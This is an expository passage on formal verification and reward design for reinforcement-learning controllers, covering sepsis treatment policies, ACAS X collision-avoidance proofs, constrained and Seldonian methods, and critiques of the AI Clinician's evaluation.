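Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies model checking to a published benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. The benchmark groups patient conditions into 716 clusters, each described by 47 measurements. Gross added a starting state that sends patients to these clusters in the proportions seen at admission. (The paper gives 717 states in the text but 718 in the formal definition.) The 25 actions combine five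 levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

The tool COOL-MC connects trained policies to Storm, an existing model checker. Starting from the first state, it gets the policy's action, adds every state that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It also labels states by their measurements, so that a property can refer to a clinical condition and not just a state number. For example, "high" organ failure means a value in the top quarter of SOFA, a standard severity score.

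Gross first computed limits that hold for every policy in the model:

| Property | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| The patient survives | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| The patient survives without ever having high organ failure | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| High organ failure and high lactate occur together | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| High organ failure occurs | 44.3% | not given |
| Low blood pressure occurs | 52.7% | not given |

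Different policies may achieve the best value in different rows, so a policy that maximises survival without organ failure may save fewer patients overall than another policy. Gross describes low blood pressure as unavoidable for 52.7% of patients, but this includes those who already have it on arrival, so the figure partly reflects patients' condition at admission rather than the effects of treatment.

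Gross then trained a neural network and verified that its survival probability was 87.51%, the highest possible. This result was almost guaranteed because the network began by copying the best policy that the model checker had found, and the software replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one during further training. The study therefore doesn't show that the method can correct a policy trained on a bad reward. It is also weak evidence that the tool can handle larger models, because the trained policy could still reach all 717 states, although keeping only the actions it chose reduced the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045.

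Checking other properties revealed behaviour that the survival figure alone would not have shown. About 22% of patients survived without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, and 54% at some point received the maximum dose of fluids with no vasopressors. In 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross concludes that the policy may be adjusting the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which could fail in new patients. Alternatively, this input may only help the network distinguish the 716 clusters.

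The probabilities are exact for the model, but the model is an estimate. In the three-state example, suppose the 0.005 comes from five reintubations in 1,000 patient-days under *Cautious*. The true daily rate could plausibly lie between about 0.16% and 1.16%. If one patient in ten still leaves the ventilator each day, the eventual risk is between 1.6% and 11.6%, so the hospital can't be sure that the policy meets its 10% limit. A program given only the 0.005 outputs 5% with no margin of error.

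More records would reduce this error but not others. The benchmark reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012, and clustering hides differences between patients in the same group. Zhao also notes that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the records only partly capture, so the model may attribute the effects of severe illness to a drug. The benchmark's creators say that nobody should use it to guide medical practice.

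### Deriving safe regions for an aircraft system

A proof can avoid estimated probabilities if the designer can bound how a system moves. One of the most detailed examples is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration. It tells a pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Engineers computed its advice from a cost function, so it has the same basic structure as a learned controller. According to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), the function assigns a large negative value to a near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also assigns a small negative value to each advisory, because unnecessary interruptions would make pilots less willing to accept the system.

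This cost function accepts some risk by design. If it assigned 10,000 to a near-collision and 1 to an advisory (invented figures), the system would issue no advisory when doing so would lower the risk of a near-collision by less than 1 in 10,000. The stated purpose of the 2016 paper is to find where ACAS X gives safe advice and where it trades safety for operational suitability.

The optimisation produces a table of scores, and the aircraft looks up its advice in flight. In the version called run 13, one part of the table has over 38 million points. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) considered it infeasible to verify each point directly. They worked out separately where each advisory is safe, then compared the results with the table.

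For an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, they began with the least a compliant pilot may do, which is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until reaching that rate and then hold it. Any other compliant path lies on or above this one. Let $h_n(t)$ be the height of the minimum path after t seconds, r the horizontal distance to the other aircraft, $r_v$ the closing speed and h the other aircraft's relative height. If the other aircraft flies level, the instruction is safe when

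$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad h < h_n(t) - 100 \qquad \text{for every } t \ge 0.$$

At every time t, the other aircraft must be either far enough away horizontally or far enough below. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that no near-collision can occur in their model if every advisory meets this kind of condition. They also derived equivalent formulas without the "for every t", which made checking the table practical.

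Suppose two aircraft are level with each other and approaching head-on at 800 feet per second. A pilot who responds at once needs 5.6 seconds to climb 100 feet, so an instruction to climb is safe if the aircraft are more than about 4,900 feet apart. The full model allows a reaction time of five seconds, during which the pilot may be accelerating downwards at a third of gravity. Recovering from that and climbing 100 feet above the original height takes 29.7 seconds, so the necessary distance rises to about 24,300 feet, most of it due to the assumption about the pilot's reaction.

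The comparison identified parts of the table that were provably safe and others where following the advice could lead to a near-collision. Jeannin and colleagues passed both sets of results to the ACAS X development team. The proof and the comparison also have limits:

- The proof assumes perfect sensors and aircraft that don't turn. The other aircraft must also keep a constant vertical speed.
- The comparison covers only the score table and leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.
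- The comparison examines the table's grid points, but the aircraft interpolates between them.
- An advisory can fail the 2015 test even though ACAS X would correct it in time with another advisory.

The 2016 work addressed the last problem by accepting an advisory if a later one could still prevent a collision. Jeannin and colleagues found this particularly useful for advisories such as "do not climb", where it exposed unexpected behaviour that the stricter test had not isolated. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues later evaluated the final version, run 15, independently, using a formally verified safety test described in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*. Verification continued over several versions of the table while the system was being developed.

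*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes another assumption by allowing the other aircraft to manoeuvre. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) derives the explicit safe regions automatically, whereas the earlier proof took hundreds of hours of human work.

Proving that individual responses are correct gives much less assurance. Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that researchers have verified about 50 properties of ACAS Xu, a neural-network version of the collision-avoidance system. One property is that the system raises no alert when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving this rules out a needless alarm in that situation, but it doesn't show that a sequence of decisions avoids a collision.

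### Repairing a policy from its failures

A counterexample gives the designer a specific failure to correct. Boetius and Leue proposed a way to automate the correction in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024). They assume deterministic dynamics and a function c(s) that is zero or higher in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The safety value of a starting state is the lowest value of c along the run from that state. If glucose must not fall below 70, for instance, c could be the glucose level minus 70. A run through 110, 85, 62 and 90 then has a safety value of −8, so its starting state is a counterexample.

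The main loop searches for counterexamples, adds them to a list of those already found, changes the policy to remove them all, and searches again. Each change should make the safety value of every listed state zero or higher while preserving as much return as possible. Simulating a full run for every small change would take a lot of computation, so Boetius and Leue train a second network, the *safety critic*, to predict the safety value.

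The critic can be wrong, and the policy may then exploit its mistakes. Each repair therefore has two steps:

1. Retrain the critic until it gives a negative value to every start that currently leads to a failure.
2. Retrain the policy until the critic gives every listed start a value of zero or higher.

If a real run still fails, both steps repeat. Repeating them may erase what the critic learned from an earlier failure, so the policy can return to its original behaviour and the loop can continue forever. Keeping old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this cycle, but nothing guarantees that the procedure will finish.

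If the algorithm finishes, the strength of the result depends on how it searches for counterexamples. A *verifier* finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so a search that finds none proves the policy safe in the model. A *falsifier* reports only genuine failures but may miss some. Boetius and Leue left all experiments to future work, so their paper gives no evidence of how often the algorithm succeeds.

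### Turning a written rule into a reward

A designer who can state a safety rule precisely can also use it during training. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) converts rules written in temporal logic into *reward monitors*, small programs that follow a run and produce a reward at each step. Like a reward machine, a monitor can remember earlier events, so it can check the drug pump's rule of one dose a day.

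Each basic statement gets a score from 0 to 1. The monitor combines these scores as follows:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 minus the score of A |
| A and B | the lower of the two scores |
| eventually A | the highest score of A so far |
| always A | the lowest score of A so far |

The algorithm builds a monitor for each part of a rule and combines them, reusing the monitor for any part that appears more than once. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, for example, the balance score falls from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. If the angle is 0.05, then 0.15, then 0.02 radians, the balance scores are 0.76, 0.28 and 0.90. The score for "always balanced" is the lowest balance score so far, so it is 0.76, then 0.28, and stays at 0.28. The designer multiplies this score by a weight to get the reward.

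When a run breaks a safety rule, the monitor replaces all later rewards with either zero or a fixed negative value. With zero, the controller loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, so it loses almost nothing by breaking the rule on the last step. A negative value increases the loss from a late violation, but the designer has to choose its size, as with any other penalty.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared these monitors with simpler ones that score rules only as true or false, and with each task's original, hand-written reward. They measured task completion in 12 environments, averaged over training. The graded monitors did better than the true-or-false ones in 11, and the hand-written rewards did best in nine. The three safety tasks come from the collection by Leike and colleagues:

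| Safety task | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | **96.8%** | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | **61.0%** | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | **53.2%** |

Frozen Lake was the exception among the 12, where the true-or-false monitor scored 62.2% and the graded one 59.0%. This conflicts with the paper's claim that graded monitors consistently match or outperform true-or-false ones. These averages combine an agent's learning speed with its final performance, so they don't show how often the final policies broke a safety rule.

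Writing a rule in logic makes its meaning exact, which helps a reviewer find mistakes. But the designer still has to choose the scores and weights, and the learner still trades off the resulting rewards against each other.

### Keeping a harm out of the trade

Another approach is to keep the harm outside the reward. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the learner maximises the return subject to a separate limit on a cost:

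$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

$J_c$ is the expected total harm, calculated in the same way as the return, and $d$ is the limit. In the earlier example of choosing the day of extubation, no penalty could reliably keep the reintubation risk to at most 5%, but a constraint can, because the learner then looks for the best policy among those that meet the limit.

A limit on an average can allow severe harm to individuals. If 99 patients have no dangerously low glucose and one has 100 hours of it, the average is one hour per patient. Zhao warns that such limits may not be enough when a violation is rare but severe, and suggests also limiting individual actions and giving clinicians authority to intervene.

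*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter constraint, which requires the patient to stay safe throughout treatment with high probability. A controller that checks a patient every few hours can miss a violation between checks, so the method adds a safety margin. Suppose lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to tissues, has a limit of 8.5 and can rise by at most 0.5 an hour. If the next check is four hours away, the level now has to be 6.5 or lower, but it could be higher if the check were sooner.

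The tests used a simulated sepsis patient, with at most eight treatment decisions per run. Each percentage is the share of 500 runs that met the safety limit after a critical time.

| Learning algorithm | Decisions at fixed intervals | Controller chooses the timing |
|---|---|---|
| CPO (with constraint) | 0.6% | **100%** |
| PCPO (with constraint) | 4.6% | **99.6%** |
| SAC (no constraint) | 0% | 25.8% |
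| TRPO (no constraint) | 0.2% | 3.2% |

Adding a constraint had almost no effect when the intervals were fixed, and flexible timing without a constraint was not enough. The results come from a learned model of one representative patient. The experiments used a constant margin instead of the calculated one, so the paper's formal guarantee doesn't directly cover these controllers.

Meeting the limit didn't ensure good treatment either. The two constrained algorithms with flexible timing were almost equally safe, but one scored 87.6% and the other only 16.0% on a measure of whether they intensified treatment appropriately. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, reports treatment effectiveness and lactate safety separately, so readers can see when an algorithm does well on only one of them.

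### Blocking an action before it happens

A *shield* checks each action the controller proposes against a list of safe actions for the current state, and replaces any action that isn't on the list with one that is. With a working shield, the controller can't carry out a forbidden action, however much reward it would bring. The safe regions for ACAS X could be used in a shield, because the proof assumes that every new advisory passes the safe-region test. The version of ACAS X tested in 2015 didn't enforce that condition, so researchers had to compare its table with the regions afterwards.

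A shield's list of blocked actions must account for the states those actions lead to. To prevent a collision between aircraft, for example, the shield must block the action that would make it inevitable, because acting once they are too close to manoeuvre is too late. This requires a model of the dynamics or a reliable bound on them. The shield also needs a safe action to substitute, and there may not be one for a very ill patient.

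The shield in Gross's sepsis study allowed only actions that maximised survival in the model, so it enforced the reward instead of an independent safety rule. A shield built this way inherits any error in the reward.

### Refusing to return an unsafe policy

*Seldonian* algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019), place the limit on the learning algorithm. The designer defines a function g that is positive when a policy causes too much harm, and chooses an acceptable error rate δ. The algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

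$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A typical version chooses a candidate policy using part of the data, then uses the rest to calculate a cautious upper bound on the policy's harm. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the existing policy stays in use.

Suppose a new insulin policy is allowed to cause low glucose on at most 10% of days, and the estimate from the reserved data is 3%. If the days are independent and equally weighted, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound by adding $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$ to the estimate, where n is the number of days. With 200 days the upper bound is 11.7%, so the algorithm rejects the policy. With 1,000 days and the same estimate, the bound is 6.9%, so the algorithm accepts it.

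Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the settings of a formula that calculates mealtime insulin from the carbohydrates in the meal and the current glucose level. It could return new settings only if a test showed with high confidence that they would not make low glucose more common than the existing settings did. Unlike with a penalty, better glucose control at other times can't compensate for failing this test. The guarantee still depends on data that represent the patient's future, and it covers only the harm that g measures.

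### Whether a limit is safer than a penalty

The main argument for limits separate from the reward is Zhao's point that an optimiser can accept a penalty in exchange for more reward elsewhere. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty works as well as a constraint when the dynamics are deterministic, a safe option exists and the learner is exactly optimal, so the argument is weaker in those cases. It is stronger for patients and traffic, which don't meet those conditions.

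Limits can also be misspecified. A limit on reintubations doesn't count a patient who dies before staff can put the tube back. If the hospital records complications only on day shifts, a constraint on recorded complications doesn't protect patients at night, and neither would a penalty. A controller can also meet any limit on reintubation by never extubating anyone, unless the reward or another constraint discourages long ventilation.

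Errors in a limit are probably easier to find than errors in a reward weight, because clinicians can judge a reintubation rate from experience. An impossible limit is also easy to notice if the algorithm reports that no policy meets it, whereas a learner with conflicting penalties always returns some compromise. The reward determines which policy is chosen among those that meet the limit, so a hospital that caps reintubation at 5% still has to decide how heavily to penalize an extra day on the ventilator relative to an hour of abnormal vital signs.

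## Evaluating a treatment reward on patient records

Sepsis is the usual test case for treatment rewards because, as Zhao explains, treatment takes many successive decisions, the outcomes are serious and large sets of records exist. In most studies, the policy chooses doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors every four hours. Different groups have trained such policies on similar records with quite different rewards, which makes it possible to compare what each reward leaves out.

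### Rewards for treating sepsis

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on records of 25,370 intensive-care stays, using the same learning algorithm for each.

| Reward | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | A fixed reward at the end for survival and an equal penalty for death | Organ damage, length of illness and the burden of treatment |
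| SOFA and lactate | Failing organs, changes in the organ-failure score (SOFA) and in lactate, plus survival | Side effects that change neither measure |
| NEWS2 | An early-warning score based on vital signs, plus survival | Organ damage that shows only in laboratory tests |
| Narrative | A language model's grading of discharge summaries | Anything the doctor didn't write down |

Even a reward based only on survival requires the designer to decide how long a patient must live to count as a survivor. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, the best-known policy trained with such a reward. In its training records, 7.4% of patients died in intensive care, 11.3% in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days. A reward for leaving intensive care alive would count about 60%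 of the 90-day deaths as successes.

The case for rewarding only survival is that improving a patient's measurements doesn't always improve the outcome. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 reply to critics by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, cites trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could lead to worse long-term survival. The drawback is that the learning algorithm gets only one reward after as many as 18 decisions and has to work out which ones affected survival.

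Intermediate rewards give earlier feedback but bring back the shaping problems that Knox and colleagues looked for in driving rewards. Tan and colleagues print the SOFA and lactate reward as

$$r_t = c_0\tanh(n_t) + c_1(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t) + c_2\tanh(L_{t+1} - L_t),$$

plus a reward or penalty for the outcome at the last step. Here $n_t$ is the number of organs with any SOFA points and L is the lactate level. All three constants have to be negative for the formula to penalise illness. Because tanh levels off, a first failing organ adds 0.76 to the first term, a second adds 0.20 and a third only 0.03.

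The lactate term can reward a sharp rise in lactate followed by a slow fall. If lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step, the penalty is about $|c_2|$. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the controller earns about $0.76|c_2|$ per step, or about $3|c_2|$ in total. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the controller has gained about $2|c_2|$ overall. Without the tanh, the rewards for the rise and the fall would nearly cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping.

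The NEWS2 reward is never positive before the last step, so a long illness that ends in survival can get a lower total reward than a quick death, much as in the glucose simulator. Suppose the NEWS2 score stays at 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1, so each step subtracts 0.5 from the total. Before any terminal reward, a patient who survives after 18 steps has a total of −9, and one who dies after four has −2. A terminal reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death changes these totals to −8 and −3. Survival gets the higher total only if the terminal rewards are larger than 3.5 in magnitude.

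The reward in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2025) has a similar fault. It favours each rise in blood oxygen and penalises aggressive ventilator settings. To avoid encouraging too much oxygen, the paper sets the oxygen term to zero whenever the level before or after the step is 95% or higher. As printed, the oxygen term gives no penalty for a drop from 96% to 80%, but it gives 14 points for the recovery from 80% to 94%, so a policy could repeat the cycle to collect those points again.

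### A reward learned from discharge summaries

For the narrative reward, Tan and colleagues had a language model grade each patient's course from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 are for patients who died, and grades 3 to 5 are for survivors, with higher grades for better recoveries. They then trained a reward function so that patients with higher grades usually have higher returns. On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.910 compared with 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

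The table shows how strongly each reward's total for a patient correlates with four outcomes.

| Reward | Death | Days free of organ support | Vasopressor use | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Narrative | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.30 | 0.59 |

The narrative reward has a weaker link with death but a stronger link with recovery. Part of the stronger link with recovery arises because the summaries include where each patient went after discharge, and the last column is based on the same information.

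The grades also contain a value judgement that many patients might reject. A patient who dies quickly gets a 1, and one who dies after a long illness that treatment couldn't reverse gets a 2, so the reward tends to favour a prolonged death over a quick one. Tan and colleagues reason that a rapid decline may have been preventable, but a family could well rank the quick death higher.

### The AI Clinician and its claimed benefit

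Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 clusters and estimated how each of 25 dose combinations moves patients between clusters. The reward is +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying, with a discount factor of 0.99 per four-hour step. They built 500 versions from different clusterings and kept the one with the highest lower bound on its estimated value.

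On the test hospitals, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. The policy recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while clinicians gave them 17% of the time. Because this reward has no penalty for using drugs, the policy will recommend them for even a tiny estimated gain in survival.

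The paper doesn't convert these values into deaths, but anyone can do so roughly. If a share m of patients die and the run lasts k steps, the value is about

$$100 \times 0.99^{k}\,(1 - 2m).$$

In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died. With runs of about 14 steps, the average in the training data, the formula gives a value of about 58 for the clinicians, close to the published 56.9. By the same formula, the AI Clinician's value of 84.5 implies a death rate below 2%. Even with no discounting, the implied rate is 7.75%, less than half the actual rate. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed. A gain this large from changing the doses of two existing treatments is hard to believe and suggests an error in the evaluation.

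### What the critics found

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined what such a policy recommends for individual patients. They trained their own model on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. One of their examples is a patient whose mean blood pressure stayed near 50 for more than ten hours, below the recommended target of 65. They argued that the reward should include short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. They also found that a policy of giving no drugs usually had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy.

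Komorowski and colleagues replied that one patient treated by a different model says nothing about the AI Clinician. That is fair. They also said that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Their answers to the other objections are less convincing, and most of the faults don't come from the reward:

| Fault | Where it arises | Would a new reward fix it? |
|---|---|---|
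| No term for low blood pressure or side effects | Reward | Yes |
| Four-hour steps can hide rapid changes | Data preparation | No |
| Some deaths after stopping vasopressors are missing | Data preparation | No |
| Some recommended treatments are rare in the records | Data coverage | No |
| Giving no drugs outscores the clinicians | Evaluation | No |
| The best of 500 versions was chosen by its estimated value | Evaluation | No |

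The deaths are missing because Komorowski and colleagues sensibly excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment and were no longer trying to keep them alive. They identified these patients as those who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the recorded period and died within 24 hours. But this rule also removes patients who died because a doctor stopped vasopressors too early, so stopping looks safer in the records than it is. The ventilator study by Prasad and colleagues had a similar gap because it included only survivors.

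Komorowski and colleagues say that the AI Clinician avoids rare decisions, and report that in 513 of the 750 clusters, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 clusters, almost a third of the total, 5% or fewer had received it.

They also defended their model of the disease by simulating the clinicians' policy, which gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. This is weak support, because a model built by counting transitions in patient records will reproduce the overall death rate in those records whether or not it can predict what a different treatment would do.

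Choosing the best of 500 versions inflates the estimate for the winner, because the winner is partly decided by luck. The test on other hospitals guards against luck in the first set of records, but it doesn't correct a bias that both sets share. The success of the no-drug policy suggests that there is such a bias.

### How a harmful policy can look good

Suppose 1,000 patients look the same in the records, but 200 of them are sicker in ways that doctors can see at the bedside. Doctors give a vasopressor to most of the sicker patients and few of the others. (All figures are invented.)

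| Group | Patients | Given the drug | Survive with it | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 800 | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Sicker | 200 | 90% | 60% | 40% |

The drug saves lives, so withholding it from everyone would be harmful. But 720 of the 740 untreated patients had milder cases, and 93.5% of the 740 survived. Importance sampling can't correct for this imbalance because the records don't distinguish milder cases from severe ones. It gives every untreated patient the same weight and estimates that 93.5% of all patients would survive without the drug.

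| | Survival | Value with rewards of ±100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual practice | 87.6% | 75.2 |
| No-drug policy, as estimated | **93.5%** | **87.0** |
| No-drug policy, if actually used | 84.0% | 68.0 |

A policy that would cause 36 more deaths per 1,000 patients appears to prevent 59. This error is called *confounding*, in which a hidden factor, here severity, affects both the treatment and the outcome. More records wouldn't remove the error, and the effective sample size doesn't reveal it, because 740 looks adequate.

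Changing the reward doesn't help either. The untreated patients would also have had lower SOFA scores, lower lactate and better discharge summaries, so the no-drug policy would look good under every reward in the earlier comparison. The narrative reward may even contain the same error, because it scores treatments as well as patients' conditions. Tan and colleagues found that it consistently penalised higher doses in patients with milder illness. Those doses may be harmful, or they may have gone to patients who were sicker than the records show.

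Komorowski and colleagues defend the AI Clinician by explaining that evaluating a no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients. In doing so, they concede that the method can rank withholding all treatment above normal care. They argue that their own policy can't have the same bias because it recommends more vasopressors than the clinicians gave. But a policy that recommends more drugs can also benefit from this bias if the patients who match it are healthier than others in their cluster.

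The same objection applies to the finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose treatment matched the recommendations. A patient who needs no vasopressor and gets none can match the recommendation exactly, while the dose given to a patient on a very high dose can differ from it widely. Patients whose doses are close to the recommendations therefore tend to be less ill, even if the recommendations are useless.

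Tan and colleagues adjust for this by comparing patients with similar age, organ failure and other measurements at the start. Their narrative policy did about as well as the survival-only policy on mortality and better on treatment burden. But their adjustment doesn't cover patients who deteriorate later, and the result for treatment burden is partly automatic. If a policy never recommends drugs, a patient's distance from the recommendation is the dose, so patients whose treatment closely matches the policy always have a low treatment burden.

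As another remedy, Lee and colleagues estimate each patient's risk of death at the start of ventilation and predict a treatment's effect from patients with similar risks. The estimate uses only recorded measurements, so it leaves out anything that only the doctor saw. It also stays fixed afterwards, so it can't reflect a patient getting worse on the second day.

An easy test is to run deliberately bad policies through the same evaluation. If a policy that gives no drugs or one that acts at random outscores the clinicians, the trained policy's score is not trustworthy either. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the evaluation is reliable, because confounding may favour the trained policy even if it doesn't favour the bad ones.

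### Counting the treatments that change

The designer can still measure how much the reward affects the recommended treatment by changing the reward, retraining the policy and counting the states in which the recommendation changes. The invented example below has four groups of patients and two doses.

| Group | Dose | Survival | Fall in SOFA | Hours until the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 97% | 1 | 24 |
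| A | High | 96% | 2 | 48 |
| B | Low | 85% | 1 | 48 |
| B | High | 88% | 3 | 72 |
| C | Low | 60% | 0 | 48 |
| C | High | 65% | 3 | 72 |
| D | Low | 62% | 1 | 72 |
| D | High | 58% | 4 | 72 |

The starting reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted by a factor of 0.99 for each four-hour step. For group B, the expected discounted reward is 70 × 0.99¹² = 62.0 for the low dose and 76 × 0.99¹⁸ = 63.4 for the high dose, so the policy chooses the high dose. Any reward for a fall in SOFA score comes at the start and isn't discounted.

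| Change | A | B | C | D | Treatments changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | High | High | Low | – |
| Add 5 for each point of SOFA | Low | High | High | **High** | 1 of 4 |
| The same, with terminal values of ±15 | **High** | High | High | **High** | 2 of 4 |
| No discounting | Low | High | High | Low | 0 of 4 |
| One-hour steps, still 0.99 per step | Low | **Low** | High | Low | 1 of 4 |
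| One-hour steps, 0.9975 per step | Low | High | High | Low | 0 of 4 |

Only the recommendation for group C holds throughout. In group D, the high dose improves the organ-failure (SOFA) score but lowers survival by four percentage points. Komorowski and colleagues see this danger in short-term targets. A clinician should review group D before anyone chooses a SOFA weight.

The change in group B comes from the discount, because a discount factor of 0.99 per hour reduces a reward three days away to 49% of its full value, compared with 83% for 0.99 per four hours. Converting the factor to the new step size removes the change. A designer who wants to test the step size should convert the factor first, then test the discount separately.

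Retraining on real records also adds noise. If retraining with the same reward and a new random seed changes the treatment in 15% of states, an 18% change under a new reward is very little evidence that the reward made a difference. The designer should therefore first measure how much the treatments change between seeds. Weighting each state by how many patients pass through it also helps, as does listing separately the changes that lower survival.

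### The length of a time step

Most sepsis studies copied the four-hour time step from the AI Clinician. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so the clinicians' value of 94.09 is their patients' survival rate in per cent.

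They trained two versions of each policy, which differ in how the algorithm estimates what clinicians would do. One uses the most similar recorded cases, and the other uses a neural network. The table gives estimated values on one-hour data, with the effective sample size in brackets.

| Step used in training | Similar cases | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 95.7 (160) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 93.8 (68) |
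| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 90.6 (30) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 96.4 (16) |

Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours, combined with the similar-cases method, gave the best and most stable results overall. The evidence for better values is weak. The four-hour policy has the highest value in one column and the lowest in the other, and the 95% range for the one-hour policy in the first column (93.5 to 97.9) includes the clinicians' value. On four-hour data, the four policies in the first column differ by less than 0.6. Sun and Tang also used a discount factor of 0.99 per step for every step size, so changing the step size also changed the time horizon.

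The larger problem may be that these estimates come from records already divided into time steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) shows how this can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 13:00 and raises the insulin dose at 13:14. With four-hour steps from noon, the usual method pairs the new dose with the average glucose from 8:00 to 12:00, which was normal. The high reading becomes part of the next state. In the data used for learning, insulin therefore appears to have been raised for no reason, and glucose appears to have risen afterward.

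In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin, this reversal occurred in more than 70% of the pairs in which staff responded to an abnormal reading, even with one-hour time steps. The order of a drop in blood pressure and the vasopressor that followed it could be reversed in the same way.

Frost and colleagues then measured the effect on 30 simulated diabetes patients. They trained three algorithms on the original irregular decisions and on versions divided into fixed time steps, with the same underlying reward. Policies trained on four-hour steps did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original data, and always worse than the policy that had produced the records. Standard retrospective evaluation did not reveal this poor performance, and on data in two-hour or four-hour steps it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved.

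The simulation made decisions at random intervals of up to two hours, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the effect may differ in size in a hospital. Even so, given this effect, the small differences Sun and Tang found between step sizes may mean either that step size hardly matters in sepsis or that an evaluation on divided records can't detect the harm.

### Judging one policy under several rewards

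Estimated values from different rewards aren't comparable, because each reward has its own scale. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024) introduces *cross off-policy evaluation*, which addresses this by scoring every policy under several rewards. The study covers ventilator settings for 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients. Its rewards combine an intermediate score for gas exchange with a final score for mortality and duration.

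Suppose policy X scores 90 on gas exchange and 60 on the final outcome, policy Y scores 75 on both, and the clinicians score 70 on both.

| Weight on gas exchange / outcome | Policy X | Policy Y | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | **84** | 75 | 70 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 66 | **75** | 70 |

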